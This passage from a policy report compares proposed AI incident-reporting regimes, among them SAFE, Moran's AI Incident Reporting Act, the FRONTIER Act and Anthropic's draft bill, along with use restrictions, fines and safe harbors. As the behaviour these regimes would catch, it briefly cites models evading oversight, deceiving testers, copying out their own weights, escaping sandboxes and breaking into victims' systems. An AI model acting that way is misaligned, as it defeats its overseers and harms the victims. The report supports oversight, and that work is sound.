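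The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a wider exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it, mainly for security incidents. According to TinyFish (2026), more than 120 organizations support the proposal. It lists nine categories of evidence that a company should preserve after an incident, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used, its permissions and any human approvals.

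Reports would go to the alliance. TinyFish points out that SAFE offers no safe harbor and that, as of August 2026, its plan to remove identifying details was only a design principle. A private alliance could offer little protection from the government in any case. Its members can promise not to use each other's reports, but that promise doesn't bind a state attorney general or someone suing a member.

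In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares SAFE with NASA's reporting system. He once reported to NASA that he had flown through the edge of restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of a controller's instruction. SAFE would have no neutral public body in NASA's role, and governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants international bodies such as the OECD involved from the start, helping to define incidents and distribute the lessons. He cites the management of internet names, where an industry-led body took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy.

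He also thinks a closed exchange would leave out non-member developers, who would go on making mistakes the members already understand. By default, he would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons. Exceptions would be narrow and temporary. The company that had the incident could correct errors but could not decide alone what is safe to publish.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting process for AI companies. He could promise that the task force will not use reports against the companies that send them, but it would not bind courts or the states, and a later administration could withdraw it. Protection like that in the 2022 cyber act requires legislation.

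Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on June 25, three weeks before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. PYMNTS, relaying a Reuters report, writes that Moran described it as an early-warning mechanism. The Secretary of Commerce would choose which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

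- A model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its testers or get unauthorized access to a system.
- Someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy them out by itself.
- A model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, and this could have serious implications for security.
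- Serious harm was likely, and only luck or somebody else's actions prevented it.

The bill therefore covers dangerous findings as well as incidents and some near-misses. OpenAI would have had to report Astra's hacking abilities if the Secretary had designated the model. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted too. The bill exempts behavior in tests designed to elicit it only if the model is not in production and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in normal use.

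The clause on near-misses is narrower than GovAI's recommendation. It requires a developer to report when a victim's firewall stops an agent from doing serious harm, but not when the developer's own network filter stops it. This would limit the number of reports, but officials might not hear about a filter that had nearly failed.

The bill's use restriction is much like the one in the 2022 cyber act. Nobody could use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative case against the developer. Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use the information in the report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. The bill would also preserve attorney-client privilege and exempt reports from public records requests.

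It makes three exceptions. Officials may use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. A developer is still liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove it with information obtained independently. And any agency may use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

The last exception greatly weakens the protection for dangerous findings. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, whose export controls took Fable 5 offline. The department could cite public safety and restrict a model based on what its developer reported. It should be able to act on an urgent warning, but the bill sets no standard for how serious the risk has to be.

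The meaning of "independently" is also unclear. An investigator might read about an escape in a report and then demand the original logs from the developer. The logs existed before the report, but the investigator might never have asked for them without it. The rule for NASA's aviation reports expressly forbids using information derived from them, but Moran's bill does not mention derived information.

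The bill also leaves a gap because it does not replace California's reporting law, which does not restrict how reports can be used. If an incident is reportable under both laws, California's attorney general could still use the state report, though not the federal one, so a developer's lawyer would have to plan for the weaker protection.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. It would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents is wider than the states' because it includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a brief escape from a sandbox does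 not count.

The Under Secretary would have to allow only staff with a specific need to know to see the reports. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and could then sue developers for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules. Those rules require a developer to follow its own safety framework, so a report could reveal that it had not done so, as it can under the state laws. The reporting section does not limit how officials may use a report, and the bill's exemption from public records requests covers assessments by outside verifiers but not incident reports.

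The FRONTIER Act does more than Moran's bill to limit shutdowns. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage that the states use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model for such a risk. A developer could therefore report a minor jailbreak with less fear of having the model suspended for three weeks, though the government might still find other grounds for a restriction.

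Both bills impose daily fines for continuing violations, so hiding an incident becomes more expensive over time. The table applies the inequality from the start of this report, assuming no underlying penalty. The incident would cost the developer $4 million in other losses, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering it. The dangerous finding would cost $100 million, with a 2 percent chance of discovery.

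| Bill | Maximum fine per day | Time until the fine is large enough: incident | Time until the fine is large enough: dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | $2 million | 18 days | 6.7 years |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million | 36 days | 13.4 years |

For an ordinary incident, either bill would be far more effective than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. For a dangerous finding, even the bills' fines may be too small. If the five-year time limit that DuPont invoked against EPA applied here, fines could total at most about $3.7 billion under Moran's bill or $1.8 billion under the FRONTIER Act, less than the $4.9 billion needed in the example. Officials also rarely impose the maximum.

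The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. Its sponsors aimed this at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary of the bill. Under the revision, state laws "more protective than the bill" would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

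This revision would make it harder to protect reports. If Congress later added a federal use restriction, a state that allowed its attorney general to use developers' reports as evidence could argue that its law protected the public better and should remain in force. Congress could avoid this problem by letting states require more reports while applying the same use restriction to every report.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. The bill would protect whistleblowers and have large developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic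 risk. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval. But other developers would also be more willing to report worrying results if they knew the government had to present evidence before acting on them. The requirement would slow the government's response, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stay available while the judge considered the case.

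| Arrangement | Recipient | What companies report | Protection | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 cyber act | CISA | Substantial cyber incidents | Use restriction; public records exemption | Subpoena and loss of protection |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members agree to limits on use | None in law |
| SAFE | The alliance | Mainly AI security incidents | De-identification planned | None in law |
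| Moran's bill | Commerce Department | Incidents, dangerous findings and some near-misses | Use restriction; public records exemption | Up to $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department and participating state attorneys general | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | Limited access within the department | Up to $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Major safety incidents | Not public | Not public |

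Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan will therefore be in the majority and Moran, a Republican, in the minority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in frontier safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it.

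The new committee leaders have also promised investigations of AI companies. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing serious danger. The bill's use restriction would keep the report out of court, but would not stop a committee from questioning the developer about it in a televised hearing.

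### When everyone can guess the sender

Removing names protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots, since only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Suppose these companies report six escapes in a year, and the government publishes only the total. A developer that reported four knows its rivals reported the other two. If one rival has already announced an escape, only one is left to identify, and engineers who move between companies may know whose it was.

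The Frontier Model Forum's agreement instead limits what recipients may do with shared information, so its protection does not depend on hiding who sent it. A legal use restriction works the same way, and Moran's would protect a developer even if its identity were known. But neither kind of restriction protects a company's reputation once the public has guessed who sent a report. To protect that, officials would have to follow Accascina's advice and publish the lesson from an incident without describing the incident itself.

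The forum warns that companies will also stop sharing if they fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. If a report explains how a new training method made a model better at hacking, a rival may also learn from it how to build a more capable model. The forum's agreement forbids using reports this way, but a researcher who has read the explanation cannot forget it, and a breach would be hard to prove. If a government received the reports instead, it could share only what other developers need to protect themselves.

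Antitrust law adds to companies' caution, because competitors that discuss their products in private may appear to be coordinating. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set out how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already settled a similar question for cyber threats.

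### The dispute over safe harbors

Justin Philip Flores argued in a comment on Accascina's article that legislators and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's escapes. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft even if its pilot reports nothing, while the public learned about most AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

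That answer does not give companies a reason to contribute to the record. GovAI's proposals for traceable agents and preserved logs are a better response because they would help regulators detect incidents independently, somewhat as radar does for air traffic controllers. A safe harbor is easier to justify if companies that do not report incidents are likely to be caught.

A safe harbor could also protect reckless conduct, as the FAA's disclosure program did for a time when Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft. The use restriction in Moran's bill has no exception for reckless or deliberate conduct. A developer that knowingly tested a hacking agent on an open network could report the result within seven days, and prosecutors could not use the report. They could still build a case from other evidence, but only if it exists and someone knows to look for it.

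Victims face the same difficulty. If an agent copied a company's database, the company could still sue the developer under Moran's bill and demand the original logs, because the developer did not create them solely for the report. But the company would first have to know who was responsible. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, and the bill does not require developers to tell anyone except the Commerce Department.

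Congress could fix this by protecting only developers that tell known victims within a few days and preserve the logs. It could also exclude reckless conduct, as the FAA does. But every added condition gives a developer another reason to worry that officials will deny it protection after it has admitted the incident. Clear conditions do less harm than vague ones, because a developer can check before it files whether it has told the victims, but it can't be sure whether an official will later consider its sandbox reckless.

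Violations that save money are harder to handle. A pilot gains nothing by descending too low, but a developer may save $3 million by skipping work on its sandbox, and complete forgiveness would let it keep the money, the outcome Arlen warned against. An AI regulator could recover the savings, as EPA does under its Audit Policy. Moran's bill as written would prevent this, because the regulator could not use the developer's report to calculate or collect the $3 million. The bill would need another exception for recovering profits, but that exception would give the developer a reason to leave the savings out of its report.
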